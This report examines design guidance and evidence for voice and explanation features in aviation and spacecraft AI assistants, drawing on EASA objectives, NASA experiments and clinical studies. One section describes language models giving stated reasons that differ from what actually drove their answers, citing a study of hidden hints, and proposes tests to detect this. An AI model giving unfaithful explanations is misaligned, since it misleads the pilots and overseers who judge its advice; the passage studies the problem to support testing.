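These cues can show that something is wrong, but usually not what. A pilot who selects an unexpected altitude may have misheard, misread the situation or turned the knob too far. The pilot may also be following a newer instruction that the assistant missed, so the assistant should ask about the altitude before treating it as a mistake.

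Frequent checking burdens users, but Issue 2 does not quantify that burden. Suppose users misunderstand 1 in 100 messages, and the assistant catches 90% of these misunderstandings but also wrongly flags 5% of the messages that users understood. In 1,000 messages, it would catch 9 of the 10 misunderstandings and raise about 50 false queries. About 85% of its queries would be unnecessary, even though its error rates seem low. A designer could reduce the burden by checking only messages where a mistake would matter, such as those giving altitudes or drug doses.

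After confirming a misunderstanding or misinterpretation, the assistant should resolve it (HF-13). It might repeat the message with emphasis on the part that went wrong, ask a question, explain the context, raise the volume, or add a visual or vibrating signal. EASA doesn't rank these methods, but the cause of the error should guide the choice. Repeating "The level below is clear" more loudly wouldn't help a pilot who heard the words but misunderstood them, and a longer explanation in a noisy cockpit gives the pilot more words to mishear.

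HF-14 covers turn-taking. The assistant should not monopolise the conversation, interrupt people who are talking to each other or distract them from other work. It can listen for a falling tone of voice, or for phrases such as "thank you" that mark the end of an exchange. A question may be for someone else, so a pause after it is not necessarily the assistant's turn to speak. EASA acknowledges that software may lack the non-verbal cues people rely on, such as a raised hand. A "not now" button would be a simple substitute.

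HF-15 calls for information about the assistant's capabilities and limits, because a human-like voice can lead people to expect too much of it. EASA's anticipated means of compliance describes this problem but not how to solve it. Stating a limit when it affects an answer would be more useful than announcing it before take-off. For instance, the assistant could say, "Route is clear of rain. No lightning data." An announcement before take-off might satisfy the wording of HF-15, but few pilots would remember it three hours later.

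### Measuring the dialogue and changing channel

Natural speech recognition can get worse during a flight because the cockpit becomes noisier or stress changes the pilot's voice. HF-22 therefore calls for the assistant to assess how well a spoken dialogue is going. Issue 2 sets no measure for this, but it says users will notice a decline when the system is less often "right first time". The share of exchanges that need no repetition or correction would be a sensible first measure.

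That share responds slowly, however. If one exchange in ten goes wrong, there is still about a 35% chance that ten in a row will go right. An assistant that relied on the share alone could miss a serious decline during a short emergency, so it would also need faster signals, such as the noise level and the recogniser's confidence scores.

Under HF-21, users should be able to turn natural speech off in favour of another channel. The system should confirm that the replacement is working and let them switch back. If the assistant detects that its recognition has become too poor, it should announce that it is suspending speech and say which channels it will use instead.

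EASA describes muting a degraded assistant as "neither sufficient nor acceptable". Muting stops the confusing speech but also the information in it. A pilot may then take the silence to mean that all is well, as in an automation-bias error of omission. The information must still reach the user, and something must draw attention to it, so moving a message to an unwatched screen would not be enough either. An assistant can still have a mute button, but the button should leave a visible or tactile channel running.

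HF-23 adds that the assistant should be able to switch between natural and procedural speech, depending on the dialogue's performance, the situation and the task. The anticipated means of compliance is to switch to procedural speech when performance drops. As written, this is hard to reconcile with EASA's statement under HF-21 that procedural speech is not an alternative when noise or a strained voice degrades the natural-language interface.

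Designers could choose the remedy according to the cause. A fixed phrase should help if the words reach the listener but their meaning is unclear, while a display is safer if noise is destroying the words. Fixed phrases probably help with noise too, since it is easier for a recogniser to choose among ten commands than among all possible sentences. Designers would need to test how much noise a procedural language can tolerate before relying on it as a fallback.

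### A misheard altitude, turn by turn

Suppose a single pilot is descending through 15,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, talking to the cabin crew while rain hammers on the windscreen. The virtual co-pilot is handling the radio, and a controller has just cleared the aircraft down to 11,000 feet, which it will reach in two minutes.

1. The assistant waits for a gap in the conversation (HF-14) and says, "We can go down to eleven thousand." Rain masks the start of the number, and the pilot hears "seven thousand".
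2. The pilot repeats "seven thousand" and sets the altitude selector to 7,000. The microphone picks up mostly rain, so the recogniser's confidence in the reply is low. The selector reading is unambiguous, though, and it does not match the clearance (HF-11 and HF-12).
3. The assistant sounds a short tone to get the pilot's attention, then changes to fixed phrasing: "Check altitude. Cleared one one thousand. Selected seven thousand." It leaves the selector alone, because the pilot may have information that it lacks (HF-13 and HF-23).
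4. The pilot asks for a repeat, and then for another. Two requests within a few seconds suggest that speech is failing (HF-22).
5. The assistant announces that it is moving to the display. The screen shows the cleared and selected altitudes side by side, with the time of the controller's message, and a vibration in the armrest draws the pilot's attention to it (HF-21).
6. The pilot selects 11,000 feet. The display shows that the two values now match, and speech stays off until the noise falls or the pilot turns it back on.

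The error was easy to detect because the selector gave the assistant evidence besides what it heard. If the pilot had planned to level off by hand, the assistant would have had only the garbled reply, and might not have detected the mistake until the aircraft passed 11,000 feet.

The design could also have prevented the error. "Eleven" and "seven" sound alike, while "one one thousand" is harder to confuse with "seven thousand". Using procedural language for every altitude would have made the assistant sound slightly less natural in step 1, but it might have made the next five steps unnecessary.

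The example assumes that the assistant heard the controller correctly. If the assistant itself had recorded 7,000, its speech, the selector and the display would all have given the same wrong value. Pilots already guard against such errors by reading a clearance back to the controller, who can correct it. An assistant that takes over the radio would have to do the same.

### What NASA learned from voice control in orbit

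In 1990, two astronauts on the Shuttle mission STS-41 controlled the cargo bay cameras by voice. According to Salazar, this was the first time anyone had controlled a spacecraft system that way. The recogniser compared each command with stored recordings of the astronaut's voice. With recordings made on the ground, accuracy in orbit fell by about 10% for one astronaut and 30% for the other. After they made new recordings in orbit, accuracy averaged 97%.

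STS-78 carried an improved version in 1996. It needed no advance training on each astronaut's voice and adapted as the astronauts spoke. Accuracy averaged 90% over the 16-day mission. One astronaut had trouble on the last day, possibly because their voice had changed pitch. Loud messages from the ground and echoes in the cabin also interfered with the system.

Even at these accuracy rates, recognition errors would be frequent in use. If errors are independent, a task with 20 spoken commands would contain at least one error about 46% of the time at 97% accuracy, and about 88% of the time at 90%. Today's recognisers are much better, but Salazar's point that no system will reach 100% still holds, so a design has to prevent recognition errors from causing wrong actions.

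Salazar's main recommendations follow from this:

- **Restrict the vocabulary at each step.** While an astronaut is moving a camera, the system should listen only for the commands that make sense at that point.
- **Require two phrases to start.** On STS-78, the astronaut said "voice command" and then had two seconds to say "activate", which made it less likely that background chatter would switch the system on. Salazar also suggests a push-to-talk switch.
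- **Provide a second wording.** If the system keeps failing to recognise "standby", the astronaut can say "go to sleep".
- **Give feedback.** The system should indicate when it is ready and what it is doing. The STS-78 crew could run several camera movements with one command, but could not see their progress or stop them partway.
- **Keep another control.** The Shuttle's ordinary switch panel remained available. Crews tend to return to the controls they know if voice is not accurate enough.

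Some words are also harder for software to recognise than for people. The consonants at both ends of "stop" carry little acoustic energy, so noise can easily hide them. "Stop" would therefore be a poor choice as the only way to halt a robot arm, even though it is the first word most people would shout.

Salazar recommends testing the exact vocabulary with realistic noise, coughs and fillers such as "um". A spacecraft cabin can reach 80 to 85 decibels. In a 2005 NASA project, noise-reduction software significantly improved recognition of men's speech at 80 decibels but worsened recognition of women's speech, perhaps because the recogniser was tuned for male voices. An average across all users could have hidden this problem.

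The final test should measure whether the system carries out commands correctly, as well as whether it recognises words correctly. A system may recognise a phrase correctly and still carry out the wrong action, for instance because the astronaut is in a different menu than they thought. Salazar counts a command as a success only if both the command and the system's response are correct.

The guidance covers only systems that wait for the user to speak first. It leaves out natural language processing, which Salazar considered too immature and too demanding for a spacecraft's computers. NASA's tests of an offline medical assistant suggest that this judgement is now dated. The advice on noise, feedback and backup controls is much less dated, because a more capable language model still depends on a microphone in a loud cabin.

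### When may the assistant speak first?

Initiative is an assistant's ability to start or redirect a conversation without being asked. The STS-78 system had a little initiative: when it was unsure of a word, it asked the astronaut to confirm with "yes" or "no". These requests interrupted astronauts while they were steering cameras, and Salazar advises against them for that kind of work.

The evidence is thin, with only two astronauts and a set of cameras, but the explanation is plausible. Steering needs continuous attention, and speaking uses the same short-term memory as solving problems. The same question might do no harm while an astronaut is choosing a file to open. Experimenters have since studied initiative more directly with the Daphne-AT prototype.

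People can also miss advice when an assistant waits to be asked. Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya often skipped advice that they had to click for. Penda also had trouble with alerts that came too early or too late in a visit, which suggests that advice should arrive after a person has formed a plan but before they have committed to it. Text alerts in clinics are weak evidence, though, about how often a spoken assistant should interrupt a pilot.

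The rules differ on how much initiative an assistant should take. NASA's standard lets the crew decide when to use a decision aid. EASA's teaming objectives need the assistant to speak without being asked, since it cannot warn of a poor decision if it has to wait for a question. Under HF-14, it may interrupt cockpit conversation if its message has higher priority and the crew is not already dealing with the matter. The second condition is harder to judge, because a pilot who has gone quiet may be working on that problem.

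A reasonable test is to compare the expected harm of waiting for the next pause with the cost of interrupting now. This gives quite different answers in different cases:

| Situation | Effect of waiting | Sensible behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide will reach its limit in four days | None for several hours | Show an advisory and raise it at the next planning session |
| An astronaut is about to open the wrong valve | Harm begins when the valve opens | Speak before that step, even during a conversation |
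| An aircraft will pass its cleared altitude in 20 seconds | Risk grows every second | Interrupt with a short phrase and show the values |
| A fire alarm is sounding and the crew is responding | Little, because the crew already knows | Stay silent unless new information changes the response |

Whether an assistant should speak up depends on its estimate of how likely a mistake is and on how bad the outcome would be. A 5% chance that someone is opening the wrong valve may justify a question if the valve vents cabin air, but not if it controls a drinking-water tap. For known hazards, designers can decide in advance how likely a mistake must be before the assistant speaks. This is much harder when a language model infers for itself what is going wrong.

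### What astronauts and spaceflight experts asked for

In *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (2025), Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and twelve engineers, instructors and scientists about voice assistants. The astronauts had spent about 900 days in space between them. The interviews took place at the European Astronaut Centre in Cologne and lasted around 30 minutes each. Participants discussed what an assistant would need, what existing ones such as Alexa lack, and whether needs differ between the space station, the Moon and Mars. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, then agreed on a set of themes.

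The first theme was flexibility. Participants wanted an assistant that could help with varied tasks, including checklists, navigation and monitoring a spacesuit, and adapt its style to the user and the moment. One engineer said that some people would enjoy a joke every five minutes while others want "military-style instructions". An instructor suggested that an assistant could learn which step an astronaut struggled with in training and, when they reach that step in flight, show a video of them doing it.

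Most participants preferred a neutral, logical assistant to one that imitates a person, particularly in an emergency. One engineer disliked the idea of an assistant that switches to a calm voice when it detects a fast heartbeat. The preference for neutrality fits NASA's ban on anthropomorphic phrasing in displays better than it fits HF-25, under which an assistant would adapt its channel to the user's stress. A designer could satisfy both by letting stress affect the length of a message and where it appears, but not the warmth of the voice.

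Reliability was the second theme, and one engineer wanted an assistant to work "ten times out of ten". No speech recogniser can do that, so the demand makes more sense for the whole system, in which a clear acknowledgement lets the astronaut catch a misheard word and a physical switch still works when speech recognition fails. One instructor would start assistants in a support role and keep them out of spacewalks until they have proved reliable. Another saw no advantage in using one for a spacewalk at the space station, where the crew can immediately talk to someone on the ground they know and have trained with.

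That argument fails on Mars or the far side of the Moon, so participants also wanted assistants to work offline. CIMON, an assistant that flew to the station in 2018, depended on a connection to Earth. One astronaut wanted to be able to change the information in the helmet visor without asking mission control. An engineer questioned where the computing hardware would go, since a spacesuit has little power to spare and the electronics must withstand radiation.

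The fourth requirement was to combine speech with other channels. Bensch and colleagues propose augmented reality, which overlays visual cues on what the astronaut sees. To make answers reliable, they suggest having the language model look up stored documents before it responds. They also suggest a knowledge graph, a database that records how things are connected, such as which valve belongs to which cooling loop. The interviews did not test whether any of these proposals would reduce errors.

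The study included only three astronauts, so it cannot show what astronauts in general want. The researchers found participants through professional networks and chose them for their expertise. All the quotations on flexibility and reliability come from the other twelve participants. No new themes appeared in the last two interviews, which suggests that similar people would have raised similar points, but this doesn't show that the list is complete or that a crew would perform better with an assistant built to match it. Some of the complaints about reliability also concern older speech systems that had to be trained on each voice.

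The case for offline use is strongest because communication delays and blackouts make it necessary, whatever the participants prefer. Flexibility needs more caution because it can reduce reliability. If an assistant rewrites a procedure for each astronaut, engineers have many more versions to check, and two crew members working together may be following different steps. It would be safer to adapt the tone, level of detail and supporting video, and to keep the names, values and order of steps the same for everyone.

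## What should an assistant's explanation contain, and does explaining help?

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper separates two kinds of explanation. Operational explainability gives end users understandable information, during use, on how a system reached its result. For example, a pilot who gets the advice "Divert to Faro" needs a reason before turning. "Development and post-ops" explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. An investigator who asks months later why the aircraft went to Faro needs a different and much longer explanation than the pilot did. Issue 2 covers both kinds in 19 non-binding objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-19).

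### What engineers and investigators need

Under EXP-01 to EXP-03, the applicant lists the people, other than end users, who need an explanation, identifies why each needs it, and chooses methods to provide it. Engineers mainly want to see how inputs lead to outputs, find remaining bias and rule out unintended behaviour. One method is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. EASA gives such methods only as examples, because most apply to networks that recognise images.

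EXP-09 calls for a record of what the system and the end user did. An airline can use it to check that its pilots use the assistant safely, and a manufacturer can use it to spot gradual changes in the data the assistant receives. After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and find when communication between pilot and assistant broke down. This may require recording cockpit sound or images. An airborne system also needs a memory unit that survives a crash.

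Little of this would help a pilot in flight. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same gap. A system that recommends a change in dosage might show how much each factor contributed: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. An engineer can use these scores to check whether the model relies on the wrong factor, but a nurse wants to know why the new dose makes clinical sense.

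Meske and colleagues propose ten design principles for explanations of the second sort, based on earlier research and on work with six nursing staff and six AI experts in Germany. Where appropriate, they favor explanations that are plausible in context over full detail about the algorithm. This should make explanations easier to read, but a plausible reason also makes a wrong dose convincing. The researchers themselves ask how to keep such explanations faithful.

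### EASA's five attributes and six kinds of content

From Level 1B upwards, the applicant's first job is to work out how much explanation the end user needs for each output that matters to a task (EXP-10). Developers often skip this step. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveyed 53 publications on explanation interfaces, all of which involved users. About 85% involved people in evaluating the system, but only 28% studied people's needs beforehand, and 17% did both.

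EASA then proposes five attributes that a regulator could assess:

| Attribute | What the objectives ask for |
|---|---|
| Understandability (EXP-11) | A clear, unambiguous form that makes sense in the context of the user's task |
| Relevance (EXP-12) | Information that lets the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate |
| Level of abstraction (EXP-13, EXP-14) | Detail that suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust; adjustable if the system allows customisation |
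| Timeliness (EXP-15, EXP-16) | A defined moment for the explanation, and more detail on request |
| Validity (EXP-17) | A valid explanation for each output that matters to the task |

For relevance, EASA lists six kinds of content that an explanation might include:

- the goal behind the decision or action
- the assumptions and context that the developers used in training
- the reasoning, such as the steps or the weight of each factor
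- the circumstances that the system selected and analysed
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of the data.

The six items are options to choose from, because an explanation with all of them would often be too long. EASA expects a trade-off between detail and the mental effort of absorbing it. A novice may need detail that an experienced controller would find tedious, and anyone in a hurry needs the short version.

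The advice on trust is more doubtful. Issue 2 suggests that users who trust the system may accept less detail, while users with low trust may want more before they accept a decision. This advice treats acceptance as the goal. A pilot who trusts the assistant too much most needs a reason to check it, so a system that explained less as trust grew would remove the evidence when it was most needed. EASA's own note on trust conflicts with this advice, because it says that a proper explanation may lower trust by warning of a malfunction.

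### Confidence and operating limits

An assistant may recommend the same airport whether its confidence is 95% or 55%. Under EXP-04, it should be able to indicate that confidence, based on measurements or a calculation of the uncertainty. For the figure to be useful, about 70 of every 100 recommendations marked "70%" should turn out to be right. A language model can write "70% sure" without any measurement to support it, so such statements shouldn't count towards EXP-04 unless the developer has compared many of them with the results.

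Three further objectives call for automatic monitoring:

- **Inputs (EXP-05).** The system checks that it is working in conditions for which the developer has shown that it performs well. An assistant trained without snow reports should notice when one arrives.
- **Outputs (EXP-06).** The system checks that its results stay within set performance limits. For instance, it could reject a diversion to an airport beyond the aircraft's range.
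- **Confidence (EXP-07).** The system checks that its confidence has not fallen below the level set for operation.

The system should record the results of all three checks (EXP-08). It should also tell end users about unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act (EXP-19), and their training should cover what to do next (EXP-18). For example, a "confidence below limit" warning helps a pilot only if there is a procedure for choosing an airport without the assistant.

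A wrong recommendation can pass all these checks. Suppose Lisbon's weather report is an hour old but looks normal. The inputs are within limits, the suggested airport is within range and the confidence is high, yet the storm has already arrived. Designers should therefore avoid presenting passed checks as approval of the advice. The green tick in Penda Health's clinics was risky for the same reason.

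### One diversion, three explanations

Suppose a Level 1B assistant is advising the single pilot on the flight to Lisbon as the thunderstorms approach. At 14:00 a controller asks for a decision by 14:02. The assistant displays:

> I recommend diverting to Faro. A storm is 70% likely over Lisbon at your 14:24 landing time, and Faro is clear. You would land at Faro at 14:36 with 42 minutes of fuel; the minimum is 30. The Lisbon radar data is 6 minutes old.

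The explanation gives the risk at Lisbon, the two facts that make Faro acceptable and the age of the most important data. It leaves out the other airports, the training data and the weight of each factor, because the pilot has no time to use them. The pilot can check the fuel on a gauge and ask the controller about the storm.

According to Issue 2, there is "no need or benefit" in explaining in real time when a situation is time-critical. That is reasonable for a manoeuvre that must start within seconds, but it goes too far when the pilot has two minutes. A pilot who sees only "Divert to Faro" can obey or refuse but can't judge whether the advice is sound.

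In the quiet cruise at 13:10, the same assistant could give a fuller account:

> Faro is the recommended alternate. The aim is to land clear of storms with at least 30 minutes' fuel left. A storm over Lisbon is 60% likely at 14:24. Faro is clear, and landing there would leave 42 minutes' fuel. Porto would leave 50 minutes, but its crosswind is near the limit. Seville is clear and would leave 33 minutes. Storm timing counted most, then fuel, then passenger delay. Diverting to Faro would add three hours by coach. The sources are the 12:30 Lisbon forecast and the 13:00 Faro report. The training data covers four years of Iberian diversions, few involving thunderstorms. Lisbon would be preferred if the storm arrives after 14:45.

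This covers all six kinds of content. It includes the coach journey because an airline may weigh passenger delay differently from a pilot who is worried about fuel. The line about training data is probably the most useful, because it shows the pilot that the assistant was trained on few cases like this one, but it is also the line a designer would be most tempted to drop. The last sentence goes beyond EASA's list by naming the change that would reverse the advice, so the pilot knows what to watch for during the next hour. The display leaves out numerical scores for each factor, which would take up space without helping the pilot choose.

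After landing, the pilot and the airline need a record:

> The assistant received the Lisbon radar data at 13:54. At 14:00, it estimated a 70% chance of a storm over Lisbon at 14:24 and recommended Faro. The pilot accepted at 14:01. The storm reached Lisbon at 14:33, and the aircraft landed at Faro at 14:36 with 41 minutes of fuel left.

The storm arrived nine minutes after the planned landing, so the flight could probably have landed at Lisbon. The record lists the arrival time separately from the information the assistant had at 14:00, so that reviewers don't judge the decision by its outcome. Events correctly given a 70% chance still fail to happen about three times in ten, so one flight can't show whether the estimate was poor. Engineers would also want the software version, the complete inputs and the results of the automatic checks.

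The record contains no explanation written after the flight of why the assistant chose Faro. A language model could easily produce one, but it might fit the reasons to the outcome. Reviewers who want the reasons should see the text that the pilot saw.

### The stated reason may not be the real one

An explanation of a conventional fuel calculation can list the numbers the software used. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, by producing likely text, so the stated reasons may not be what led to the answer.

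Suppose the diversion assistant favours Faro mainly because most Lisbon diversions in its training data went there. It displays "Faro clear", which is true but had little influence on the choice. The pilot checks the weather, finds it clear and learns to trust the assistant. When Faro has fog, the assistant may still recommend it and cite its long runway. The earlier explanations were accurate about the weather, but they wrongly led the pilot to expect the advice to change with it.

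An explanation is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. According to *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks for explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to the intended user. These goals can conflict, because a readable explanation of a large model's calculation leaves most of it out.

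In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail was not a sign of honesty.

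Both models are well behind today's best, and exam questions with planted hints are very different from weather and fuel data. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current cockpit assistant would give an unfaithful reason. But they show that developers can't assume faithfulness and have to test for it in their own model and task.

Objective EXP-17 should deal with this, but it is a single sentence with no means of compliance. It doesn't specify whether a "valid" explanation has to be true, faithful or both. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, includes ways to evaluate explanations and could give applicants a starting point.

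A developer could also test faithfulness directly by changing the inputs. If the assistant says its advice depended mainly on storm timing, delaying the storm by an hour in a simulation should change the advice or at least lower the assistant's confidence. Changing a factor absent from the explanation, such as the order of the airports in the data, should make no difference. Such tests can expose an unfaithful explanation, though they can't cover every question a pilot might ask.

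Another test is whether users notice faulty reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers scrambled the explanations for the AI's suggested insulin doses without telling the clinicians who received them. With only ten cases, the test can't settle much, but the method would suit a cockpit simulator. If pilots accept a diversion as readily with scrambled reasons as with sound ones, the explanation isn't helping them judge it.

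The safest option may be to keep the language model out of the decision, as Lopez-Francos and colleagues do in their ammonia-alarm prototype. In a diversion assistant, ordinary software would compare the airports and the language model would describe the result. The developer would then only need to check that the description matches the calculation, which is much easier than finding out why a large model recommended Faro.

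### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A faithful explanation should help people catch an assistant's mistakes, because they can see when a recommendation rests on bad reasoning. The FDA's criterion that clinicians can independently review the basis for advice reflects the same hope. Experiments provide only weak evidence that explanations help in this way.

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each saw nine written cases with chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, according to The Hospitalist. The explanations were images that highlighted the X-ray areas behind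 each prediction. Each clinician saw six predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model, according to the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet.

Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. *From model failure to system harm* reports that biased AI predictions cut this by 11.3 percentage points and that explanations gave no significant protection. With explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference of about 2 points could be due to chance, and the plausible range ran from roughly 3 points worse to 7 points better. Explanations may have helped a little, but even a 7-point benefit would leave a loss of about 4 points.

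The kind of explanation probably matters. A highlighted image shows which area influenced the model's output, but not why. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the lung may fill in the reasoning themselves. The 2023 result is therefore stronger evidence against highlighted images than against explanations in general.

Other studies of medical images also find little benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain after adding the explanation amounts to one more correct scan for every five surgeons and was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the explanation last, so practice could account for some of this gain. The review rated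 only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

Different forms of explanation had almost the same effect in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. The 121 participants received advice from an AI model with one of three kinds of supporting information: figures on the model's performance, the contribution of each factor, or similar examples. All three groups detected 60–62% of infections, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule. The advice probably accounts for most of the improvement, although no group received it without supporting information.

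These two studies measured overall accuracy, which can rise even if people accept more wrong advice, as long as the advice is usually right. An evaluation therefore has to count how often people follow wrong advice. Asking users how much they trust the assistant is not a substitute. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, who were mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

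Some evidence suggests that explanations help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training reading radiology reports. In some tasks where both the reader and the AI were wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction led readers to the correct answer. The researchers think the explanations made people reflect on their own judgement. This is a benefit, but it is more dangerous when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong.

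Reliance on advice also varies between groups. The nurses' study contrasts its result with a 2025 experiment on 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct than on incorrect advice and mostly kept to their own judgement. Specialists who classify skin images every day have a strong opinion of their own to compare with the software's. An astronaut working outside their own field may not have one, so results from specialists could make an explanation look safer than it would be on a spacecraft.

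### Controllers and drone operators

Air traffic controllers were better at spotting mistakes when they could see what an AI system was reacting to. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to watch two systems direct simulated traffic and comment aloud. Hawk follows fixed rules and decides one instruction at a time. Falcon finds the most efficient plans for all the aircraft that affect one another. Both systems highlighted the "relevant" aircraft, those that limited what the system could safely do with a given aircraft. Falcon also displayed its full plan.

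The highlights made some errors obvious. Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers saw that the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case they couldn't understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. Falcon's plans contained more information, but controllers found them harder to interpret.

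Controllers didn't always trust a system when they could see its reasons. They became more negative about a system that repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, and they could distrust one that was safe and easy to follow if it didn't meet their professional standards. Distrust is a good outcome if it is deserved. The findings are preliminary, and the controllers were watching traffic rather than directing it. Procter and colleagues did not measure whether the highlights would stop a busy controller from accepting a bad instruction.

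An older study of drones is less encouraging about people under time pressure. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 90-second recordings of search missions to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. The drones changed course by themselves and displayed their reasons, some of which were wrong. For example, one drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it.

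When two drones acted at once, 64% of the online workers given short explanations followed both events, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. Each worker watched only one of the five recordings, so the difference is only a few people. Many participants complained that things happened too fast, which supports the difference. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted a false detection of a person, even though the drone's video was on the screen.

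Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't show this because nobody watched the drones without explanations. Participants might have accepted the false detection just as readily from an alert with no explanation.

To save viewers' attention, the drone display showed a detailed explanation only when the software's confidence was below a set level. The flaw in this rule is that it also hides the details when the software is confident but wrong. In one recording, a drone reported with high confidence mist that wasn't there, so viewers got the short version, and only two of the seven experienced participants noticed the mistake.

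### Making wrong advice easier to reject

EXP-16 allows an assistant to give long explanations only on request, which saves attention and lets experts skip what they know. But people ask when they are already suspicious, and a plausible wrong answer doesn't make them suspicious. The Penda Health clinicians who left click-to-open advice unread would probably leave the reasons unread too. It would be better to always display the one or two facts on which the advice depends and give the rest on request.

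The user should be able to check those facts without relying on the assistant. A controller can judge a 12-knot speed difference from experience, and a pilot can read a fuel gauge. The check has to be easy to do properly, because citations that seemed to support a wrong answer misled physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. It also has to fit the time available. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% of the online workers said they looked at both videos.

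On the Moon, a helmet display could show evidence over the ground it refers to. In *Designing for Human Operations on the Moon*, Bensch, de Medeiros and colleagues (2024) tested navigation displays with 25 astronauts, instructors, scientists and engineers in a virtual-reality model of the lunar surface. Apollo astronauts had to rotate paper maps in their heads, and the lack of air made objects look closer than they were. Two Apollo 14 astronauts climbed for two and a half hours towards the rim of a crater and turned back because they couldn't find it.

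An assistant that recommends a detour could use such a display to mark the steep slope it wants to avoid, and the astronaut could compare the marking with the view. Near the lunar south pole, where NASA plans its next landings, long shadows may hide the slope, so astronauts would be unable to make this check in some of the places where a wrong route is most dangerous. The study compared ways to present navigation and did not test ways to present reasons for AI advice. Participants' reactions followed trends similar to those in real-world tests, which suggests designers can try early versions in virtual reality. The researchers recommend adding touch and a stronger sense of the wearer's own body to future simulations.

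The study also reviews earlier research comparing displays that give pilots an overview of their situation with displays that give precise guidance. Pilots with the overview strayed further from the planned route, but their workload was generally lower and they were less likely to fixate on the display. Explanations involve a similar choice. Giving a reason for each turn helps an astronaut follow the route, while showing the whole plan makes it easier to notice if the route leads to the wrong crater.

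Another common suggestion is to display uncertainty, and general warnings are the weakest way to do so. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. A general warning gives users no reason to doubt one case more than another, so a numerical estimate of uncertainty for each case should work better, provided that it matches the assistant's past accuracy.

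People may also find a simple chart easier to use than a paragraph. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, a basic display of each outcome's probability was effective, while a written logical explanation alone did not raise users' satisfaction. Satisfaction is a poor guide to safety, though. In the experiment reported in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the assistant was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not track the assistant's accuracy. The developers are now adding signs of the model's certainty to the interface, and will need to test whether these make clinicians more doubtful when the assistant is wrong.

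Pilots can learn part of the explanation in training, before the flight. EASA calls this "latent explainability". A pilot who already knows how the assistant works can interpret its advice without reading a long explanation during a storm. Training can cover the assistant's training data and typical errors, because these don't change from one flight to the next. Classroom teaching is unlikely to be enough, since it did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. Simulator sessions in which the assistant is sometimes wrong would be closer to how the controllers learned to distrust Hawk and Falcon.

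When the assistant has little confidence, it may be better to make no recommendation. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a strategy that reduces automation bias by withholding some of a model's recommendations. The diversion assistant could show the weather, fuel and flight time for Faro, Porto and Seville, with a note that its confidence is too low to rank them. The pilot would lose some help in a difficult case, but would have to compare the airports before choosing one.

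## What happened when spacecraft assistants were tested with crews?

Daphne-AT, a fault-diagnosis assistant from Texas A&M University, helped students resolve many more simulated life-support faults than they did without it. Trained crews in a NASA habitat were not significantly faster with it. NASA's Human Research Program funded the work as one of seven projects on crews that have to cope without mission control. The project's stated goal was to produce standards and guidelines for such assistants, which is harder to do from both results than from either one alone.

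### How Daphne-AT handles a fault

Daphne-AT is a virtual assistant for treating anomalies in the environmental control and life support system, which keeps a spacecraft's air and water safe. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Treatment in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Dutta, Balcells-Quintana and colleagues, 2020) sets out its requirements and a plan to test it first in a laboratory and then in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), NASA's sealed habitat for simulated missions at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Two of the developers had also worked on a satellite-design assistant with a similar name. *Daphne* (Viros i Martin and Selva) describes a trial of that assistant with nine people at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

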